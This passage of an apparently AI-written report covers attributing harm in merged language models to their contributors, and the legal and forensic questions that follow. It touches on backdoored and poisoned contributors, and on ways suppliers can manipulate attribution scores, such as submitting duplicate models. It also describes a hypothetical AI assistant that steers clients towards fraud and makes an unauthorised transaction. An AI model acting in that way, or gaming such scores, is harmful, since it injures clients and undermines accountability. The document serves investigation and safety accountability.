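where $R$ is the width of the range in which the contributor's effects can lie. C's effects lie between 0 and 30, so 100 samples give a margin of 4.1 points at 95% confidence. But an investigator who has only sampled some orders does not know that range. In principle, adding a contributor can change a compliance rate by anything from −100 to +100 points, and with $R = 200$ the guaranteed margin is 27 points. The standard error of 1.5 points calculated earlier from the spread of C's effects is more useful in practice, though it depends on the sample having captured that spread.

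If the investigator reuses one set of answers for each coalition, sampling more orders reduces the error from sampling orders but not the error from using too few requests.

### Graders and reference points

Compliance rates also depend on whoever, or whatever, grades the answers. Suppose a grader misses a fraction $a$ of the harmful answers and wrongly flags a fraction $b$ of the others. A true rate $v$ then appears as

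$$b + (1-a-b)\,v$$

When the investigator subtracts one score from another, the added $b$ cancels and the difference is multiplied by $1-a-b$. A grader that misses 10% of unsafe outputs and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones would reduce C's leave-one-out effect from 30 to 25.5 points and the total from 42 to 35.7. Each contributor's share of the total would stay the same.

Grading errors can distort a contributor's measured effect when that contributor changes how answers look. Suppose the grader catches every harmful answer, but A makes refusals longer and more discursive, so the grader wrongly flags 15% of refusals as harmful when A is present and 5% when it is absent. The full merge then appears to comply with 54.1% of requests instead of 46%, and the merge without A with 62% instead of 60%. A's measured protective effect falls from 14 percentage points to 7.9, and testing more requests would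 not correct this. An investigator could check for this bias by having people grade a random sample of answers from each coalition without knowing which model wrote them.

The choice of reference point can change the results more than any of the sampling errors. Suppose the raw version of the base complies with 30% of the requests, and that figure replaces the base's score while the other seven scores stay the same. The total to explain drops by 26 points, from 42 to 16. Each contributor's Shapley value falls by a third of that drop, or 8.7 points, which leaves C with 6.8 instead of 15.5. The leave-one-out effects don't change because none of them uses the score of the base alone.

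Scoring the empty coalition as zero, a common convention that Lin and colleagues follow, causes a smaller error of the same kind. With raw compliance rates, it adds the base model's 4% to the contributors' shares, or 1.3 points each.

### Training runs and curvature

Leave-one-out and Shapley values use contributors that already exist, so randomness in training does not affect them. Only DARE's random draws and any randomness in generating answers can change their results between runs. Influence functions are more sensitive to training randomness because they estimate what a different training run would have produced.

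*f-INE* (2025) reports that a model's loss on the same example varies considerably between training runs, and that influence scores therefore vary too. Shuffling the training data alone changed one example's score substantially. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) concludes that attribution should predict how the whole range of possible models depends on the data. An example can change that range without changing the average, for instance by making one run in twenty very harmful and the rest slightly safer.

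Someone assigning blame might ask whether an example tends to make models harmful, or whether it made this particular contributor harmful. Retraining many times with and without the example answers the first question, but it may not answer the second, because the contributor came from a single run. Mlodozeniec and colleagues give some theoretical support for influence functions by deriving them as a limit of differentiating through the steps of training, without assuming that the loss is convex.

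Scores for groups of examples are somewhat more stable than scores for individual ones. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) studies models for tabular data trained on synthetic tasks, and compares scores for single tasks with scores summed by the process that generated them. The figures measure stability across random seeds and training checkpoints:

| Method | Single tasks | Grouped by source |
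|---|---|---|
| Influence functions | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| TracIn | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| TRAK | 0.78 | 0.84 |
| Similarity of internal representations | 0.70 | 0.72 |

TRAK is another gradient-based method. Grouping probably helps because similar tasks can swap places in a ranking without changing their group's total. An investigator could therefore name a dataset or a teacher model with somewhat more confidence than a single training example.

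Approximate curvature is another source of error. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) compares several approximations by how well they predict the results of actual retraining. More accurate curvature gave better predictions. The full Hessian did best and K-FAC worst, with EK-FAC in between. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 41 to 60% of the total approximation error in the three cases for which the paper gives figures. But Sindlinger and colleagues found that EK-FAC's correction did not clearly improve attribution, and used K-FAC to save a pass over the data. The two results are compatible because they tested whether the top examples contained a particular property, not how well the method predicted the results of retraining.

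With step-by-step solvers such as LiSSA, the result also depends on the number of steps. In a direction with curvature $c$ and step size $\alpha$, the proportion of the answer still missing after $J$ steps is $(1-\alpha c)^{J+1}$. If $\alpha c$ is 0.5, almost nothing is missing after ten steps, but if it is 0.001, 37% is still missing after a thousand. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) shows that these low-curvature directions are essential for good estimates, and reports that tuning the solver can take a lot of resources. Two investigators could use the same method on the same files and get different rankings because one stopped sooner, so a report should include the solver settings.

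### Whether the methods agree

No published study seems to have run all four methods on the same unsafe merge. The methods measure different things, so their results would differ even without any error. For C in the running example, leave-one-out gives 30, the Shapley value gives 15.5 and the gradient at the base gives 0. A useful study would compare each method with the result it is supposed to predict, such as the effect of removing a contributor or retraining one.

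The closest comparison covers only training-data methods. In November 2026, *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* tested twelve methods on seven base models, each fine-tuned with adapters on five tasks. The methods belong to four families, based on gradients, the model's internal states, text embeddings from a separate model, and word overlap. For each fine-tuned model, every method scored the same 1,000 training documents.

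Methods from the same family agreed moderately on the full ranking. Agreement was low between families and negligible between gradients and embeddings. This pattern was similar for all seven models.

The study also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only within a family, and between families only word overlap and embeddings exceeded 65%. These figures may overstate agreement because the test fits a separate weight for each case and that weight can be negative, so a method that always ranked documents in the opposite order would score perfectly.

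Some of the disagreement came from superficial features of the data. Word-overlap methods often matched documents because both used the same prompt template. Methods based on gradients, internal states and embeddings sometimes grouped safety refusals with answers about the model's knowledge cutoff date, an unrelated subject. An investigator tracing a refusal failure could therefore get examples that have little in common with it except that the model was not solving an ordinary task.

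None of the twelve methods involved retraining, so the comparison cannot show which family is right. Stable results cannot show this either. *From Behavior to Provenance* notes that two methods can each give reproducible rankings and still disagree about which examples matter. The November 2026 study warns that someone acting in bad faith could exploit this by choosing whichever method supports a claim already made. Choosing the method before seeing any results would make this harder.

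### Submitting the same contributor twice

A supplier can change its share of the blame without changing what its model does. Suppose 60 points of harm appear only when B and C are both present, so each has a Shapley value of 30. B's owner then submits B twice under different names, and either copy produces the full harm when combined with C. The three models can join in six orders. C completes the harmful combination in four of them, because at least one copy of B is already present. A copy of B completes it only in the two orders that begin with C. C's value therefore rises to 40, and each copy of B gets 10, so the owner's total falls from 30 to 20.

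| Copies of B | Shapley: B's owner, C | Banzhaf: B's owner, C | Leave-one-out: B's owner, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 30 | 30, 30 | 60, 60 |
| 2 | 20, 40 | 30, 45 | 0, 60 |
| 3 | 15, 45 | 22.5, 52.5 | 0, 60 |

The leave-one-out column adds up the effects of removing each copy separately. With two copies, B's owner seems to have contributed nothing, just as D and E seemed to earlier.

Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, study this problem for data markets, where suppliers want larger shares. They assume diminishing returns, meaning that a contributor adds less when more of the others are present. They then prove that submitting a second copy never lowers the owner's total Shapley value and often raises it. The owner's total Banzhaf value stays the same after one extra copy.

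When harm needs two contributors, by contrast, each adds more when the other is present. Copying a contributor shifts its Shapley average towards its effect in small coalitions, which is zero here. A supplier can therefore reduce its blame by copying its contribution when the harm comes from the combination. In the running example, C's supplier could lower its share from 15.5 to 10.5 by submitting C twice, if the second copy did not change any merge that already contained the first.

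Banzhaf values are only a partial defence against copying. B's owner still has 30 after the first copy, but C's value rises from 30 to 45, so the values no longer add up to 60. Scaling them down to fit gives B's owner 24 and C 36, so copying again reduces the owner's share. Treating all the copies as one player works better because it restores the even split under every rule, if the investigator recognises them as copies.

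In a real merge, a second copy usually changes the model. Task arithmetic with fixed coefficients would apply B's changes twice, and averaging would give B more weight relative to C. The calculation fits best when the developer halves each copy's coefficient if both are present, which keeps B's total weight constant. Duplicates can also arise innocently. The three nearly identical Qwen models described earlier came from different accounts, and their owners may not have known of one another. Comparing task vectors before the calculation would reveal such duplicates, but someone would still have to decide how similar two contributors must be to count as one.

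### Other ways to manipulate the scores

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested manipulation of attribution scores in federated learning, where participants repeatedly train a shared model without exchanging their data. One of ten participants added a small amount of synthetic data to its training to look more valuable. That participant had ranked last on Shapley scores in all nine combinations of dataset and model, and afterwards it ranked between second and seventh. Its leave-one-out score also rose. A standard defence that filters out unusual updates almost never caught it.

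Some of the increase in score may have been justified. Gao and colleagues describe the attack as preserving accuracy, but in their results accuracy changed by between −4.4 and +7.1 points. Where it rose, the synthetic data may have made the participant more useful, so a higher score would be correct. The result may also not carry over to merged language models. The experiments used image classifiers, and the participant could adjust its behaviour after every round, while a supplier who uploads one finished model to be merged later gets no such feedback.

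Scores for training data can also be manipulated. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri, 2024) shows that an adversary can systematically alter influence scores for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use manipulated datasets to inflate payments based on attribution, tested on image classification and text generation. One attack needed only the ability to query the model and increased payments by 185 to 643%. It exploited the tendency of many attribution methods to give unusual examples high scores.

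In all three studies, the manipulator mostly stood to gain money or credit. A supplier facing blame would instead want a lower score, or a higher one for somebody else. Gao and colleagues found that one participant's manipulation also changed honest participants' shares, lowering most of them. If the score measured harm, such a change could shift blame onto a supplier who had done nothing differently.

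## Use in investigations and liability disputes

An investigator who blames a contributor may have to defend that finding before a regulator or a court, where the contributor's supplier can bring in experts to challenge it. The investigator then has to show which files they examined, how often their method goes wrong and why other explanations fit less well. Even a sound finding describes only a contributor's effect on the model. Whether the supplier should pay for the harm is a separate question that can depend on what the supplier knew and on the choices of the developer who merged the models.

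### Evidence from weights, logs and outputs

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes a process for investigating AI incidents that starts from what the investigator can obtain. White-box access covers the weights, training data and training records. Grey-box access covers a deployed system's records, such as logs, prompts and retrieved documents, but not the weights. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs.

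In an example from Dehghantanha and Homayoun, a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients towards a fraudulent product and then makes an unauthorised transaction. The model's provider links the steering to poisoned fine-tuning examples, a finding they grade as high-confidence. The firm has only its logs, prompts and documents, but it can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, which supports a medium-confidence finding. A regulator who sees only outputs can show a pattern of harmful answers, but cannot tell whether the model or its inputs caused them. The provider has also updated the model by then, so the regulator's confidence is low.

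Someone investigating a merge often has a mixture of these, because they can download the contributors' weights but not the data behind them. What they can find out depends on which part is missing:

| What the investigator has | What they can find out | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and training data | Each contributor's effect and share, and the training examples that probably mattered | Whether an example really caused the behaviour, until someone retrains without it |
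| Weights only | Each contributor's effect and share | Which training data caused the behaviour |
| Logs, prompts and retrieved documents | Whether the input or a faulty tool explains the answer | Which contributor was responsible |
| Outputs only | How often the model gives harmful answers | Whether the cause lies in the weights at all |

If the merged model is on a public hub, a regulator or an injured person can download it and get much better results than the regulator in the example. They should download it early because the uploader can delete it or replace it with a repaired version, even though Dehghantanha and Homayoun rank weights among the most stable kinds of evidence.

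Their high grade for the provider's finding seems too generous if it rests on influence scores alone. They describe such techniques as indicators, not automatic proof, and influence rankings can change between training runs. Retraining without the suspect examples would support a stronger claim. A finding based on removing a contributor from a merge is easier to defend, because the investigator measures the effect of the removal instead of estimating it.

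### Records that others can check

Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing weights and datasets when collecting them. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one bit of the file changes the code. For a merge, the investigator should hash the merged model, the base model and every contributor, along with the files that define the chat template and how text is split into tokens. The investigator should also record who handled each copy.

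Hashes can show that nobody has altered the files since the hashes were recorded, but not that those files produced the harmful answer. To establish that link, Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, time-stamped record that ties an answer to the exact model version, settings and retrieved documents. They list this as a capability the field still lacks. A firm that runs its own merged model could come close by logging the hash of the weights with every answer.

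The merge recipe includes the merge rule, the coefficients, the versions of the base model and software, and any random draws. The best check is to rerun it and compare the result with the released weights. If the two agree up to rounding, the recipe is hard to dispute. If the investigator had to estimate the coefficients from the weights, they should repeat the removal tests across the range of plausible values and report whether the conclusion changes.

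The investigator should also fix the test requests, the grader and the attribution method before testing any suspect, and save every answer. Otherwise a supplier can reasonably ask how many other tests the investigator tried first.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun's list of possible causes includes poisoned data, backdoors, manipulated inputs and a swapped model, as well as the possibility that nobody attacked anything and a working model simply gave a harmful answer. Most of the rival explanations for a merge have a fairly cheap check:

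| Rival explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The base already had the weakness | Run the same requests on the base alone |
| The user's input or a retrieved document caused the answer | Replay the conversation with that material removed |
| The deployed file was not the released merge | Compare the hashes |
| Someone fine-tuned or compressed the model after merging | Rebuild the merge from its recipe and repeat the requests |
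| The suspect's changes damaged the model in a general way | Test ordinary abilities, and swap the suspect's task vector for a random one of the same size |
| The harmful answer was a rare accident | Repeat the request many times on the merge and on the base |

Sampling margins and a check of the grader cover only part of the error, and do not show how often the whole procedure identifies the wrong supplier. To measure that, someone could build merges with one deliberately faulty contributor and have the investigator try to find it without being told which one it is. If the investigator made no mistakes in 60 such trials, the true error rate would probably be below 5%. The trials should resemble the real case, because success at tracing planted backdoors is weak evidence that the investigator can trace harm that needs two contributors.

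### The cost of a false accusation

Bin Adil and Aamir designed their merge-recovery tool, modelDNA, on the view that a false accusation is worse than a missed match. Someone may find a missed match later with better evidence, but a false match can damage a supplier's reputation as soon as it is public, and most people who read about it won't be able to check the calculation.

The tool therefore names a parent model only when the probability is at least 0.90. Between 0.50 and 0.90, it reports that the evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. When it cannot compute one of its signals, it fills in the average for unrelated models, so missing evidence never counts against anyone. At most, it reports that the weights are statistically consistent with descent from a given model.

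It also prints the scores that unrelated models usually get next to each result. Bin Adil and Aamir saw the need for this in a 2025 dispute, when an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between weight statistics of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Huawei denied that its model came from Alibaba's. People argued about the number alone for days before they saw that unrelated pairs score roughly 0.3 to 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir describe two other disputes, one also about where a model came from and one about whether a model lived up to its marketing. None of the three concerned harm from a merge.

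The tool made no false matches among 107 unrelated pairs, but its true false-match rate could still be as high as about 3%, or higher because the pairs overlap. At 3%, checking 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about 30 false matches. An investigator who found a suspect by searching a whole hub would need further evidence, such as a record that the developer downloaded the model.

The tool's caution could also exclude useful evidence, because in most civil cases a claimant only has to show that something is more likely than not. A probability of 0.8 could therefore matter in court even though the tool would not report a match. However, Bin Adil and Aamir fitted the probabilities to synthetic models, and they advise trusting the rankings more than the exact values.

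### Admissibility in US courts

US federal courts screen expert evidence under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. The party offering an expert must show that the testimony will help the judge or jury and rests on enough facts or data, and that the expert applied reliable methods reliably. Judges also use questions from the Supreme Court's 1993 decision in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, none of which is decisive on its own. They ask whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been published and peer reviewed, how often it goes wrong, whether there are standards for using it, and whether experts in the field generally accept it.

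All four families of attribution methods have a research literature, but very little of it concerns harmful merges. They differ more on the other questions:

| Method | Testing | Error rate | Standards and acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Anyone with the files can repeat it | Calculable for sampling, and measurable for the grader | The idea is familiar, but there is no agreed way to rebuild a merge |
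| Shapley values | Anyone can check the arithmetic, but no experiment can show that a division is fair | Same, plus the error from sampling orders | The formula is standard, but the choice of players and reference point is not |
| Reading weight changes | Possible with planted faults | Known only for a few small experiments | New, with no standards |
| Influence functions | Requires retraining | Unknown for merges, and rankings vary between runs | Common in research, but families of methods disagree |

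Leave-one-out results have the best chance of being admitted as evidence, because the other side can repeat the experiment and object to particular choices in its design. With Shapley values, a court might accept the score of every coalition as evidence and treat the shares calculated from them as a proposal for dividing the damages.

A published error rate can also mislead a court if it was measured on a different kind of model from the one in dispute. When Bulut had GPT-6 Astra read weight changes, it wrongly flagged 7 of 320 clean models, or about 2%. Those were all full fine-tunes of one small model, so the rate doesn't establish how often the procedure would wrongly flag clean adapters. The same procedure also missed all 48 backdoored adapters.

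A proposed Rule 707, not yet in force, would extend the requirements of Rule 702 to AI output that a party offers without an expert. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, public comment ran from August 2025 to February 2026, and in June 2026 the judiciary's Standing Committee on Rules of Practice and Procedure sent the proposal back for further study. The drafting committee planned to consult technical experts that autumn. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds that the American Bar Association opposes the rule as redundant. Law360's latest report, *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. Even if they revive it, the rule could be years away, since Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May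 that it was more than three years from taking effect.

The rule would rarely affect an attribution study, because an expert would normally present the study and Rule 702 already applies to experts who use AI. It would matter if a party submitted GPT-6 Astra's assessment of a weight file without an expert. Under the revised draft in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), the party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its output, though in exceptional cases a court could accept other proof of reliability.

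The draft's commentary is still a useful guide to what judges may ask. It suggests considering whether anyone has validated the process in circumstances similar to the case, what records the system keeps, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether the opposing side and independent evaluators can get access. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find its method unreliable, though studies showing a low error rate can overcome this. An investigator who uses an AI grader should expect the same questions about it.

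### But-for causes and NESS causes

Courts usually begin by asking whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act (the but-for test). For a merge, this is close to measuring a leave-one-out effect, except that a lawsuit is normally about one harmful answer, while a behaviour score covers many.

The scores still give some information about a single answer. In the running example, the full merge complies with 230 of the 500 requests, and the merge without C complies with 80. Even if all 80 are among the 230, removing C would have prevented at least 150 of the harmful answers, or 65%. Removing B would have prevented at least 210, or 91%. If the harmful answer was typical, B and C were each more likely than not a but-for cause. The percentages add up to more than 100 because many of the answers needed both.

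Rerunning the actual request gives better evidence, because C makes no difference to some of the 230. If the model picks its words partly at random, the investigator should run the request many times on each merge and compare how often the harmful answer appears.

The but-for test fails when either of two causes would have been enough to cause the harm. If two fires merge and burn down a house that each would have destroyed alone, neither is a but-for cause. Likewise, neither contributor D nor contributor E is a but-for cause of the model's failure to refuse, because either one alone stops it refusing.

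Legal scholars developed the NESS (necessary element of a sufficient set) test for such cases. H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré laid its foundations, and Richard Wright named it. Under the test, something is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that together were enough to produce the harm, and the set would not have been enough without it. D is a cause because merging D alone into the base produces the harm, and the base by itself does not. E is a cause for the same reason.

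| How the contributors produce one harmful answer | But-for causes | NESS causes | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both of two are necessary | Both | Both | 1/2 each |
| Either of two is enough | Neither | Both | 1/2 each |
| Any two of three are enough | None | All three | 1/3 each |
| The first is enough and the second does nothing | The first | The first | 1 and 0 |

The last two columns agree because being a NESS cause and having a Shapley value above zero both require some coalition that gives the harmful answer with the contributor and refuses without it. The two conditions are equivalent as long as adding a contributor never turns a harmful answer into a refusal. An investigator who has tested every coalition can therefore apply the NESS test without running anything else.

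Protective contributors make it harder to decide which sets of contributors are sufficient to produce a harmful answer. Suppose B alone gives a harmful answer, A and B together refuse, and A, B and C together give the harmful answer. B alone should not count as sufficient, because A was also in the merge and would have stopped it. It is reasonable to call a set sufficient only if it still gives the harmful answer whichever of the other actual contributors are added. By that standard, B and C together are sufficient, neither is sufficient alone, and both are causes.

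The NESS test gives only a yes or no answer, and it can identify people as causes even when nobody would think of suing them. The base model and the merging software, for example, are part of almost every sufficient set. Courts use further rules to decide which causes are close enough to the harm to create liability.

### Dividing damages

When a court finds several defendants liable, it may have to divide the damages among them. The economists Samuel Ferey and Pierre Dehez have argued that Shapley values can help courts do this more consistently. The shares add up to the whole loss, which the injured person is entitled to recover, and two defendants who could each have caused all the harm alone share the damages instead of both owing nothing.

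Each contributor's share should be calculated for the harm in question, not averaged over many requests. If one harmful answer appears in every merge that contains both B and C and in no other, B and C each get half of it. If another appears in every merge that contains B and in no other, B gets all of it. Across all 500 requests, B's share of the behaviour is 82% and C's is 37%, which add up to more than 100% because A's share is negative. Using those averages in a lawsuit about the second answer would hold C's supplier partly responsible for something C did not affect.

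A court is unlikely to order B's supplier to pay A's supplier, so a negative share such as A's has no obvious place in a judgment. But how the investigator removes A's share affects how much the other suppliers owe. Under the three defensible calculations shown earlier, C's share of the harm ranged from 27% to 37%, so C's supplier would owe between €27,000 and €37,000 on a loss of €100,000.

A contributor's causal share of a harm does not show whether it was at fault. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds of responsibility. Someone has causal responsibility for whatever they helped to bring about, and role responsibility for the duties that come with their position. Legal responsibility means having to pay or accept a penalty, and moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise. A person can help cause harm without being legally responsible for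 it, and an employer can be liable for harm that only an employee caused.

Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of US tort law, percentages of responsibility depend on both the strength of the causal connection and the nature of each person's conduct, including whether they knew of the risk. A Shapley value is relevant only to the causal connection.

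A weighted Shapley value can account for fault by dividing joint effects unequally. If A is left out, B and C raise the score by 56 points, of which 26 come from B alone and 30 appear only when both are present. Splitting the 30 evenly gives B 73% of the total and C 27%. If a court decided that B's supplier had hidden a known flaw and deserved three times the weight of C's supplier, B's share would rise to 87% and C's would fall to 13%. No test of the models can determine these weights, so the investigator should leave them to the court.

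### The developer who did the merging

The tables so far leave out the person who merged and released the model. That person chose the contributors, the rule and the coefficients, and was the only one who could test the result before release. In the Gemma 2 merge, for example, the supplier of the no-refusals model had no control over the coefficient of 1.5 that brought out that model's harmful effect.

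One can include the developer as a fourth player. Assume that without the developer there would have been no merge, so users would have had the base model, which complies with 4% of the requests. Every coalition without the developer then scores 4, and every coalition with the developer scores what it did before. The Shapley shares of the 42-point increase change as follows:

| Party | Developer left out | Developer included |
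|---|---|---|
| A's supplier | −19.0% | −11.7% |
| B's supplier | 82.1% | 44.2% |
| C's supplier | 36.9% | 24.4% |
| Developer | – | 43.1% |

The developer's share is almost as large as that of B's supplier, because the merge needed both the developer and B. This result depends heavily on what users would have done without the merge. If they would have downloaded B by itself, much of the harm would have happened anyway and the developer's share would be smaller.

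The parties' conduct may matter more than this calculation. C's supplier could have tested C thoroughly and found nothing, but the developer could have found the fault by sending the merged model 500 requests. A developer who released the merge without doing so, or who tested only mathematics and code, took less care than a supplier who tested C thoroughly.

It would be wrong to automatically blame the developer who merged the models. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for a system's faults without having created them or being able to understand them. A developer who merges a model with a well-hidden backdoor could be in a similar position, because ordinary safety tests would probably miss it. Ryan and colleagues suggest that engineers set out in advance who is responsible for each task, and keep evidence that each person did theirs.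 For a merge, this could be a short record of where each contributor came from, which tests the developer ran on the merged model, and why they chose the merge coefficients.

With many contributors, this record may be the only clear evidence of who was supposed to check what. When many people each contribute a little to an outcome, it can be hard even in principle to find anyone responsible, which political theorists call the problem of many hands.

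### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* notes that developers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Member states still have to write the directive into national law, and some are late. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported five days before the deadline that Austria's government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

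A company that merges models and sells the result would be a manufacturer. A contributing model seems to fit the definition of a component, which can be any intangible item integrated into a product. If a defective component makes the whole product defective, the component's maker and the product's manufacturer are both liable, and an injured person can claim the full amount from either one.

The injured person therefore may not need any of the attribution methods. They have to prove that the merged model was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, and the directive makes each step easier. Once a claimant shows that the claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence while protecting trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't comply, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal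 link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. The defendant can try to rebut these presumptions.

Attribution matters when someone wants to hold a contributor's supplier liable, or when the merging company has paid and wants to recover part of the money. The directive leaves the division of liability between companies to national law, which may or may not allow it to be based on Shapley values.

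The supplier escapes liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the design of the larger product or to the instructions of that product's manufacturer. The supplier of the no-refusals model could use this defence by pointing to the coefficient of 1.5, and C's supplier could argue that C was safe until somebody combined it with B. However, a court judging whether a product is defective has to consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the foreseeable effect of other products used with it. A supplier that publishes a model on a hub where people routinely merge models would struggle to argue that merging was unforeseeable. It is unclear how courts will weigh these arguments, because the directive does not mention merging.

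The merging company has fewer defences. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence will not work if a few hundred test requests would have revealed the defect, though it might work for a hidden backdoor. Someone who modifies another company's product can also argue that the defect lies in a part they did not change, but that would be difficult after an ordinary merge, which changes nearly every weight.

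The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so many contributors, such as hobbyists who upload adapters or merges, would normally be exempt. A company that supplies software free of charge in the course of its business can still be covered. If a company builds a hobbyist's faulty adapter into a commercial model, the company is liable for the damage and cannot use the directive to recover anything from the hobbyist. It also cannot recover from a small firm that supplied a software component if the company waived that right by contract.

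The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), property damage or loss of data. It covers property unless its use was exclusively professional, but it does not cover data with any professional use. A business that loses customers because its merged chatbot insulted them would need another legal route. Claims generally expire after ten years, so a company that merges models has reason to keep the weights, merge recipe and test results for at least that long.

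Claims that depend on fault remain under national law. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, describes the difficulty of assigning responsibility along the chain from model developer to final user as part of this debate. Reviving the 2022 proposal might not solve that problem, because a legal review cited by Ryan and colleagues found that it did not address the technical side of identifying causes.

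### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act can determine what evidence exists after an incident, although it is a safety law and does not itself compensate anyone. Its main record-keeping duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Dehghantanha and Homayoun summarise the relevant articles, which require these systems to be able to record events automatically so that investigators can reconstruct how they functioned. Providers must keep technical documentation, and the Act also covers how long they keep the logs. Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, and a company using the system must inform both the provider and the authorities when it identifies one.

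Logs will not show which contributor caused a fault, so the technical documentation matters more for a merge. It has to describe how the provider used, integrated or modified pre-trained systems from third parties, and a merge recipe would naturally be part of that description. The provider must report an incident if there is a reasonable likelihood that the system caused the harm, even if the responsible contributor is unknown, and generally has 15 days to do so. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes. Leave-one-out tests on copies are compatible with this rule, but repairing the deployed merge first might not be.

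Duties towards the rest of the supply chain are weaker. A company that turns a general-purpose model into a high-risk system takes on the duties of that system's provider. It must have a written agreement with its component suppliers about the information and technical access it needs. But suppliers who publish components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from this requirement, unless the component is itself a general-purpose model. Most adapters on public hubs would probably be exempt.

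A developer who only merges general-purpose models and releases the result may have few duties under the EU AI Act. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission suggested treating someone who modifies such a model as its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Merging takes almost no computing power. The threshold is a poor fit for merges, because changing a merge coefficient takes seconds and can make a model much more dangerous.

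Investigators also need to check, for each case, which parts of the Act were in force when the incident happened. Stanciuc notes that an amending package has delayed a core part of the Act and that other parts are not yet in force, so the logs and documents an investigator hopes to find may not have been compulsory at the time.
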